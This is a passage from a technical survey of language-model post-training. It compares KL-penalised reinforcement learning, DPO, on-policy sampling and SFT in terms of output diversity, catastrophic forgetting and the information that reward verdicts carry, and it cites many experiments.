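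Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target distribution. It uses the good output that is most likely under the reference model as an anchor, and raises the rewards of the other good outputs just enough to make them as probable as the anchor at the optimum. In the example at $\beta = 1$, B's reward becomes $1 + \log 3.5 \approx 2.25$, and the optimum becomes (0.487, 0.487, 0.026). In the experiment with 1 and 2, many of the runs with MARA produced the two numbers almost equally often without losing correctness. On open-ended questions for Qwen3-1.7B, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the penalty, and 4.0 with GRPO. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these results are weaker evidence that MARA increases diversity.

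*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the penalised optimum gives a nonzero probability to every output the reference model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true, but it is of little practical help when an output's probability is $10^{-43}$, because the model will almost never produce that output.

Kruszewski and colleagues raise a more serious objection. They argue that the limiting target $\pi^+$ keeps all the variety among correct answers, since it removes the wrong answers and leaves the rest in proportion. They attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, together with a penalty too weak to counter the reward term. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) makes a similar case against reverse KL. To test their view, Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language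 in which a computer can check proofs. They kept $\pi^+$ as the target and varied the divergence between forward and reverse KL. Settings near forward KL gave the best pass@256 of all the methods they compared, and settings near reverse KL gave the best pass@1. Changing the divergence can therefore preserve variety even when the target stays the same.

The dispute is partly about what counts as variety. GX-Chen and colleagues want every good output to be highly probable, while Kruszewski and colleagues want to preserve the reference model's proportions. The distribution (0.778, 0.222, 0) is biased towards A by GX-Chen's standard but ideal by Kruszewski's. The causes of low variety are easier to separate by experiment. If a trained model's correct answers have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, the target distribution explains the lack of variety. If the ratios have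 become more extreme, as they apparently did with the two numbers, something in the optimisation is responsible.

Variety can also reduce accuracy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions of the KL penalty when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept the model's outputs more random than was useful. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes making preference tuning more mode-seeking, arguing that mode-seeking training often performs better.

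### DPO as likelihood training for the same optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, aims at the reward-tilted optimum without sampling from the model. It starts from the standard statistical model of human comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. This makes the probability that people prefer output $y^+$ to output $y^-$ a function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

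RLHF fits its reward model to such comparisons by maximum likelihood. DPO instead solves the formula for the optimum for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, but it is the same for both outputs and cancels from their difference. Putting the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

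$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

This is maximum likelihood on people's choices between texts rather than on the texts themselves. Its gradient also has the shared form, with a positive weight on the preferred output's score function and an equal negative weight on the other's. Both weights shrink as the model learns to rank the pair correctly.

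The comparison data determine how often an output appears in training, whereas in reinforcement learning this depends on sampling from the model. If half the comparisons are A against C and half are B against C, with the correct answer always preferred, the first step at $\beta = 1$ changes the logits of A, B and C by (0.25, 0.25, −0.5), and the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same. If only A is compared with C, the step is (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the ratio rises to 5.8.

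DPO reaches the tilted optimum only if the preferences are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model implies. Under that model, when two answers differ in reward by 1, people prefer the lower-reward answer about 27% of the time. If they never prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap implied by the policy widens, and training pushes that answer's probability towards zero whatever the value of $\beta$.

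Some developers use DPO to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages intended to make single answers more reliable without making other good answers too rare for later training to find. On held-out prompts, these stages raised both the average reward and the best reward among many samples. This suggests that DPO doesn't have to narrow a model, at least when developers choose the data with the risk of narrowing in mind.

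### When the two routes coincide

In practice, RLHF usually produces better models than DPO. This is puzzling if the two have the same optimum, because RLHF's reward model and sampling take a lot of computation and would seem unnecessary. Swamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons that trained it, and that sampling from the language model adds none.

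They prove that the two routes lead to the same set of optimal models under certain conditions. The main condition is that reward models and policies are equally expressive, meaning that every reward function in one class corresponds to the log-probabilities of some policy in the other. Optimisation must also be exact, and the version with a reference model requires the policy class to include the true optimum. The condition on expressiveness is plausible because developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy.

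To see where the theory breaks down, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise online posts. They used the DPO loss throughout and changed only the data. Offline DPO trained on the original human comparisons. Online DPO sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the model, ranked them with a reward model trained on the *same* human comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o then judged how often the results beat summaries written by people:

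| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, twice as long | 52.2% | |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training outperformed offline training without any additional human data, and at 1.4 billion parameters the extra training steps explain only part of the gain. The explanation that best survived testing is a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that for many tasks it is easier to recognise a good output than to produce one. A simple rule for recognising good summaries takes fewer comparisons to learn than a procedure for writing them. Online training learns the simple rule first and then searches only among policies that are optimal for such rules. Offline training has to search among all policies with the same limited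 data. This explanation is supported by the finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating, and they tested two such cases. When the task was to write a two-word summary, online DPO reached 23.2% and offline DPO 21.9%. When the reward was word overlap with a human summary that the model couldn't see, the scores were 0.352 and 0.354. Both results fit the prediction, but each change affected more than the relative difficulty of checking and generating. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement, and a reward that depends on hidden text is hard for any reward model to learn, so the reward model's rankings may have been poor. The models are also small by current standards.

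The argument is stronger for RLVR, because an automatic check of a final answer is far simpler than a model that can solve the problem, and developers don't have to learn the check from data. The information argument also changes, because each check of an output produces a fact that no existing dataset contained.

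## Training on fixed text and training on the model's own samples

Online and offline DPO share a loss function, so the gap between them in the summarisation experiment came from the outputs each trained on. Likelihood training and reinforcement learning also differ in the text they train on. Pretraining and SFT use fixed text, while the policy gradient averages over text the model has just written.

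### How sampling from the model changes training

When a model trains on its own samples, each update changes the answers it trains on next. With GRPO, it also changes how much each problem contributes, because a group of samples that are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal. A problem on a fixed list therefore contributes little while the model almost always fails it, more once the model solves it some of the time, and little again once the model almost always succeeds. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, call this an endogenous curriculum, because the problems that drive training change even though the list stays the same.

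An output that the model never samples during reward-weighted training contributes nothing to the estimated gradient, however high its reward would be. Its probability may still change, because outputs share parameters and probabilities sum to one, but no update is based on its reward. Likelihood training, by contrast, can directly raise the probability of a proof in the training text, even if the model would produce that proof only once in $10^{100}$ attempts.

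The two kinds of training also differ in the text the model learns to continue. In likelihood training, it predicts each token after a passage that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, only 13% of outputs are free of mistakes after 200 tokens. In the rest, the model is continuing text unlike its training data, and it has had little practice at recovering. On-policy training includes such text because it uses the model's own samples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that a learner can do better when an expert advises it on situations it has reached itself than when it learns from fixed examples by the same expert.

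### From human text to fresh samples

Training data can be nearer to or further from what the current model would write. Human text is usually the furthest. Another model's answers may be closer, depending on the two models. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B-IT forgot much more than Qwen3-14B-Base, which belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test outside the training tasks, the fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

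Samples the model generated earlier are closer still to its current distribution. In rejection sampling, they often come from the model as it was before training began. Other methods generate new samples at the start of each epoch, or reuse a batch for a few steps. Samples from the current parameters are the closest.

### Correcting for stale samples

Large runs rarely use perfectly fresh samples. *Off-Policy RL* (2025), a technical blog post, lists the usual reasons: generation lags behind training, developers take several gradient steps per batch, and the generating software may use different numerical precision from the training software. If $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that produced the samples, importance weighting recovers the policy gradient:

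$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{gen}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y)}\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

If the old model gave an answer 20% of the time and the current one gives it 40% of the time, each copy in the batch counts double. The correction is exact on average, but because the ratio for a long output can become extreme, PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio $\rho$ for each token and limit its effect. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximise

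$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, this expression stops growing at $\rho = 1.2$, and the gradient beyond that point is zero. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.8 reaches it at 0.96. The limit therefore restricts rare tokens much more in absolute terms. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, got much better results with 0.28 instead of 0.2. CISPO, another variant, caps the ratio but keeps the gradient, so a token with a ratio of 3 still contributes to the update, but by a limited amount. *Off-Policy RL* reports that this works better in practice and makes older samples usable.

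Capping the ratio makes the average gradient wrong, even with unlimited samples. A baseline also no longer cancels out, so adding the same positive constant to every reward pulls the probabilities of samples whose ratios exceed the cap back down towards those the generating model gave them, whether or not the samples were good.

Without an importance ratio, repeated reinforcement learning on one batch becomes likelihood training weighted by reward. The model converges to the distribution that generated the batch, multiplied by the reward and rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally likely and earn rewards of 1 and 0.5. Training to convergence on a batch of these answers gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and more training on it changes nothing. If the updated model generates a new batch and is trained to convergence on that, the better answer's probability rises to 4/5.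 Further rounds raise it to 8/9 and eventually close to 1, so repeated likelihood training maximises reward here when the model regenerates the data each round.

Stale samples have become a bigger problem as developers train agents on long tasks. RLHF Book reports in its 2026 lecture on regularisation that drift from the model that generated the samples is now a bigger problem than drift from the initial model. In TMax, a recipe for training agents to use a computer terminal, instability increased when tasks took more than 10 turns and did not occur when they took fewer than 5.

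One response is to replace the ratio as the measure of drift. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the ratio is 10, although the distribution has hardly changed. If it rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the ratio is only 1.19, which is within PPO's limit. DPPO, a 2026 method, estimates the change in probability, which is 0.0009 in the first case and 0.15 in the second, and ignores tokens for which the change is too large.

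### Forgetting old skills while learning new ones

The source of the samples seems to matter most for *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during training on something new. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO on the language tasks and REINFORCE on the robot task, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. For SFT, they used correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

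A higher learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so comparing a single pair of runs would show little. They therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, old skills got worse as the new one improved, most of all when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains caused a sharp fall in the old skills.

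Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and tested each model on the other two tasks, harder mathematics and two safety datasets. The SFT answers came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each method, the table gives the gain on the new task, followed by the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

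| Model | New task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

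On IFEval, the models also learned less from reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the difference. Smaller gains can't explain the Countdown results, where the models gained more than twice as much from GRPO as from SFT and the other scores rose slightly.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images as well as text, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. With SFT, accuracy at the end of the sequence was on average 10.4 points below each task's best, and with GRPO it was 2.3 points below. SFT also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly. This comparison is less even than the one in *RL's Razor*, because the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT. SFT also learned one of the later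 tasks, questions about pathology images, much better, scoring 62.2% against GRPO's 41.3%.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* repeated the comparison using jigsaw puzzles, a task absent from existing pretraining corpora. Models trained with SFT learned the task quickly but forgot a great deal of their earlier knowledge, while models trained with reinforcement learning learned more slowly and kept it.

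### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Training a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so they built a toy task from images of handwritten digits. A small network sees a digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and forgetting meant losing that skill.

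The forward KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. A quadratic fit gave $R^2 = 0.96$, compared with 0.93 for reverse KL and 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the fit for forward KL was weaker, with $R^2 = 0.71$.

The toy task shows how equally accurate models can differ in KL. Suppose the original network gives each even label a probability of 0.19 when it sees an even digit, and 0.05 to the odd labels together. SFT that labels every even digit as 0 moves the network to a reverse KL of 1.66 from the original. If training removes only the odd labels and leaves the even ones in proportion, the distance is 0.05. (Forward KL would be infinite in both cases, because the original network sometimes produces labels that now have zero probability.)

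The researchers used such a minimal relabelling, which amounts to the success-conditioned distribution $\pi^+$ of the original network, as an "oracle" dataset for SFT. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning caused roughly the same amount of forgetting as that network had shown. In this setting, forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, and likelihood training can reach one with little forgetting if the data follow it.

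The rule is less reliable in language models. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. They also tested "Self-SFT", which is SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training. On MMLU, Self-SFT gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a lower KL than SFT on the larger model's answers (3.0 versus 9.2) but a bigger drop (14.0 points versus 11.9).

Self-SFT's heavy forgetting is surprising, because its training data are samples from $\pi^+$ and it should therefore resemble the oracle. A likely reason is the size of the output space. A network can learn the whole distribution from samples when there are only ten possible labels, but when answers are long and each prompt has at most five samples, it can only learn those particular answers, and it makes them much more probable than $\pi^+$ does. At a lower learning rate, Self-SFT forgot less but did worse on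 the new task than with the original settings, even after more epochs.

Other evidence on KL is mixed. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues trained five models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on school arithmetic. Safety and helpfulness fell as KL grew, though less in larger models. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that KL did not fully predict forgetting when Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to answer science questions.

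*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models that had moved almost equally far from the original, by a measure other than KL on the new task. The model trained on a teacher's feedback on its own samples kept 95% of its earlier performance, while the model trained with SFT kept 83%. KL on the new task is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting in language models, but it doesn't determine how much they forget.

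### Own samples or negative weights

GRPO differs from SFT in both the source and the weights of its outputs. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues ran four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Samples from the current model | Fixed answers from other models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative weights | GRPO | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| Positive weights only | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | SFT |

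REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO like SFT. At the same accuracy on the new task, the two methods that used the model's own samples stayed much closer to the original model in KL divergence. Since this form of REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's fresh correct answers, its advantage over ordinary SFT must come from the source of the training answers. The experiment covers only one task and one small model, but the REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues are consistent with this.

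Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by arguing that reinforcement learning is biased toward the solutions to a task that are closest in KL to the original model. They call this RL's Razor and prove a version of it. The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, rewards of 0 or 1, and policies that form an exponential family containing a perfect policy. It also assumes that each round of training fits the model to its current correct outputs, either exactly or with errors that add up to a finite total. These assumptions are consistent only in a limiting sense, because they also require every policy to give every output some probability, which a perfect policy can't do.

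The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't in general form an exponential family. Small gradient steps also don't fit the model completely. In the three-answer example, where A and B are correct, the closest policy that is always correct would keep A and B at 3.5 to 1, with a reverse KL of about 0.11 from the original model. With exact gradient steps, the ratio reaches 26 to 1 and the KL about 0.24 by the time C's probability has fallen to 0.1%. SFT on B alone would approach a KL of 1.61. On-policy training therefore stays fairly close to the original model in this example, but it doesn't reach the minimum KL.

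The difference may also arise because outside text contains tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared ordinary SFT data with the model's own samples and found many "confident conflicts" in the SFT data, where the model was nearly certain of the next token but the example had a different one. Such tokens are rare in the model's own samples because the model seldom picks them. Leaving these tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting in the paper's tests.

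SFT on correct examples can still harm a model's performance on earlier tasks if the examples have a consistent style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves this for a simple linear classifier in which several outputs express the same correct answer. SFT learns which of these outputs are more common in the examples, and this can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. Exact policy gradients avoid this problem if the model starts out treating equivalent outputs alike, because the updates then treat them alike too.

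### The disagreement with Lai and colleagues

All three groups agree that the KL penalty isn't the main reason reinforcement learning forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't use one. Chen and colleagues got similar results with and without it, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. When Lai and colleagues removed it, average accuracy over the seven tasks fell only from 60.0% to 59.5%, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. Removing the chain of thought also made little difference.

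They disagree about the reason. In the first version of their paper, Lai and colleagues attributed it to how the updates change the weights. They defined the "forgetting risk" of an update as its size in the parameter directions that matter most for earlier tasks. Under their assumptions, the expected risk of a reinforcement learning update is the SFT risk multiplied by the variance of the reward, plus an error term. For rewards between 0 and 1, that variance is at most 1/4.

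This theorem concerns a single update, so a method that takes smaller steps but needs more of them to learn the task may forget just as much by the end. The REINFORCE experiments also count against attributing the low forgetting to how GRPO computes its advantages, because plain REINFORCE forgot little without that computation.

In their revision of June 2026, Lai and colleagues dropped the theorem and proposed that in reinforcement learning the model learns mainly from examples it can already answer some of the time, and that examples beyond its ability cause few harmful updates. The REINFORCE experiments don't rule this out, because REINFORCE also learns nothing from a prompt on which every sample fails. Self-SFT is a better test because it too leaves out prompts without a correct sample, and the model still forgot heavily. Selecting prompts may help, but it isn't enough to prevent forgetting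 when the answers come from an earlier version of the model.

### Why a mode-seeking objective can forget less

SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning with a penalty, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forward KL covers modes and reverse KL seeks them. Chen and colleagues examined this puzzle in a simulation where the target has an "old" peak with 75% of the probability and a "new" peak with 25%.

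The first experiment used a model with a single peak, which started at the old peak. By the time the model's overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL therefore led to less forgetting, as the usual reading predicts.

They then gave the model two peaks, one near the old target and one between the two targets. Forward KL now lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak. Reverse KL moved the second peak to the new target and left the first almost unchanged. A pretrained language model is probably more like this two-peak model, because it already has many separate behaviours and one of them may be near the new task. When the second peak started further from its target, reverse KL also caused forgetting.

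However, the simulation gives the two methods different information. Forward KL used samples only from the new peak, so nothing in the data favored keeping the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for a similar model that the optimum of such training gives the old peak zero probability. In that paper, the target for reverse KL explicitly includes the old peak. In real training, the KL penalty would supply that part of the target, but runs without a penalty also forget little. The simulation makes the result less paradoxical but doesn't identify its cause.

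### How fresh the samples need to be

Generating new samples at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested a less frequent schedule on two Qwen models. At the start of each epoch, the model wrote new answers to the prompts, and ordinary SFT then trained it on the correct ones. This schedule matched or exceeded the target accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on samples saved from a GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Strictly on-policy data therefore seem unnecessary, as long as the samples change along with the model.

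The model's own outputs also help when developers use SFT to teach a series of tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) had models rehearse earlier tasks using their own answers. With a rehearsal budget of 1%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost an average of 2.3 points on earlier tasks instead of 13.9. That loss was 46% smaller than with ordinary rehearsal data.

Data that follow the model can cause forgetting of their own, however. Shen and colleagues saved the successful samples from GRPO runs and used them for SFT in two ways, either in their original order or shuffled. The samples and settings were the same, so only the order could explain a difference. They measured forgetting by how far each problem's pass rate ended below its best value during training:

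| Model and task | Order | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | Original | 23.2% | 51.9% | 7.9 |
| | Shuffled | 26.0% | 59.4% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | Original | 53.2% | 71.2% | 12.4 |
| | Shuffled | 57.0% | 77.6% | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | Original | 51.0% | 79.6% | 9.5 |
| | Shuffled | 47.9% | 79.2% | 7.2 |

In all six settings they tried, the original order reached higher peaks and then lost more. The later samples overwrote what the model had learned from earlier ones. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, who measured performance on tasks other than the one being trained. A model can keep its general abilities during reinforcement learning and still lose solutions to some of the problems it is being trained on.

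Reinforcement learning can also fail to preserve performance on other tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the favourable results came mostly from outdated or very similar tasks. They built a sequence of newer, more varied problems that combine images and text, and found that standard reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting on it. They argue that the usual KL penalty misses this forgetting because it measures drift on the current task, while the damage occurs on prompts from earlier ones. KL on the new task could be a weaker predictor of forgetting for the same reason, since a model may hardly change on its current prompts and still change a lot on others.

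## How much information each training signal carries

Text from a corpus gives a model a token to learn from at every position, while an RLVR rollout of any length usually gives it a single pass-or-fail result. Information theory lets us estimate, in bits, how much less the model can learn from that result. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event to which the model assigned probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less likely events carry more information.

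### Labels and verdicts

Let $p$ be the model's pass rate on a question with one correct answer. A labelled example reveals the answer and carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A verdict on an answer that the model has sampled carries, on average, the entropy of the pass rate:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Labelled answer (bits) | Verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
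| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

The first row is roughly the position of an untrained model guessing one token from a list of 100,000.

A pass carries as many bits as the label, because it also identifies the correct answer, but passes are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits and a failure carries only 0.014 bits.

If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, a label carries at least as much information as a verdict on average. The verdict appears to carry more in the last row only because the two columns cover different cases. The label column assumes that the model's favourite answer is right, while the verdict column also averages over the cases where it is wrong. In those cases a label would carry more information than its column shows, because it would name the right answer.

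The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) points out that a labelled answer carries its full $-\log_2 p$ bits only when developers don't have to find it by sampling. If they do, they need about $1/p$ rollouts, and the information per rollout falls to roughly that of a verdict. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers therefore provides no more information than reinforcement learning. It has a loss on every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so everything new about the task comes from the check used to select the answers.

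### The cost of long rollouts

Toby Ord extends the count to frontier models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the next token carries at most about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a well-trained model that uses the context has only about 3 bits left to gain. Ord puts reasoning rollouts at more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per generated token. A rollout for a long agent task might take a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord estimates that moving to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

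Ord checks the figure of 3 bits per token against GPT-4's storage capacity, assuming about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model would have room for 3 bits per token. But networks seem to store much less. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured about 4 bits per parameter in a small model. At that rate, GPT-4 would have room for only 0.4 bits per token. A model probably retains much less information than it receives in pretraining, although the gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning would still be enormous.

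Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and that some of the information in web text has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. Ord also suggests that, with so few bits, models would keep improving on the tasks developers train them on but would pick up fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. The bit count alone can't establish this hypothesis.

### Pass rates near one half

If the count is right, reward training needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. When every rollout fails, the verdicts have zero entropy. Pretraining and midtraining raise the pass rate to a level where verdicts become informative. (A rare success does carry many bits, which is an argument for giving hard prompts extra weight.)

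The count also predicts that training is most efficient when about half the rollouts succeed. A verdict carries 1 bit when four of eight rollouts succeed and 0.54 bits when one does. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this prediction. When only one or two of eight rollouts solve a problem, the model makes a new set of attempts starting partway through a successful rollout. When six or seven succeed, the new attempts start partway through a failed one. The loss excludes the replayed part, so the model learns only from what it writes afterwards.

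On software tasks, the method reached the ordinary run's best score, within the noise of the evaluation, 2.01 times as fast for Qwen3-14B and 1.55 times as fast for Qwen3-32B. On mathematics, the speedups were 1.68 and 1.23 for two smaller models. These results support aiming for a 50% pass rate, but they don't show that entropy is the reason, because the number of success-failure pairs and the chance that a group contains both outcomes also peak there. For the 14B model, the average number of usable groups per step rose from 25.9 to 36.7. Some of the time saved in the software runs came from not having to generate the replayed text.

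### How many parameters reward training needs

John Schulman argues in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) that if verdicts carry so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to store it. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model and trains a small *adapter*, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. The *rank* is the width of the thin matrices and can be as small as 1.

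The REINFORCE update multiplies the score function by the advantage. The score function depends only on the model and the rollout, so any information about the reward must come from the advantage. The update can change billions of weights, but the multiplication adds no information about the task. With a pass or fail reward, each rollout therefore contributes at most one bit. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. Those rollouts provide at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters.

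The true total is probably even smaller. When a question has one correct answer, $K$ verdicts can only reveal which of the sampled answers is right, if any. *sft v rl* uses this to derive a limit of $\log_2(K+1)$ bits per question. With 32 rollouts, that is about 5 bits per question, or about 50,000 bits for the whole run.

The experiments were consistent with the prediction. Rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics when the learning rate was tuned separately for each setting. In supervised training on larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind once they seemed to reach their capacity. Schulman adds that one bit per episode may be a limit only for policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learned to predict its environment could extract more information from the same episode.

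Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their adapter combines fixed random matrices using a handful of trained numbers, which different layers can share. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the school arithmetic problems, with GRPO and with SFT:

| Trained parameters | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
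| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each can hold 208 bits. The run produced about 90,000 verdicts, so the limit of one bit per verdict is far above what the model had to retain. Some of the improvement may come only from answer format, because the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K before training in the paper's other experiments. But training 13 parameters on harder problems also raised the average over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning. The researchers caution that they tested only mathematics. Small updates worked best in large models, and Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models.

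Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), however, conclude in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* that very small adapters, including rank-1 LoRA, limit reasoning performance. They compared more than twelve kinds of adapter on reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy was 40.5% before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning, 42.5% with a rank-32 LoRA adapter and 40.7% with VeRA, which trains only a few scaling vectors.

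However, the main comparison used the same learning rate throughout, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. The smallest adapters may simply have trained too slowly. PiSSA, a LoRA variant with different initial weights, scored 0.2%, so the number of parameters was not the only thing that mattered.

### Why a few bits can change so much

It is puzzling that reward training works so quickly when it supplies so little information. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (Gernitis, 2026), a Stanford course project, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 100 steps with 16 rollouts per step. The 1,600 verdicts carry at most 200 bytes of information, yet accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose from 37.5% to about 52%. At 3 bits per token, about 530 tokens of ordinary text would supply as much information, but training on a page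 of text would not be expected to produce a similar gain.

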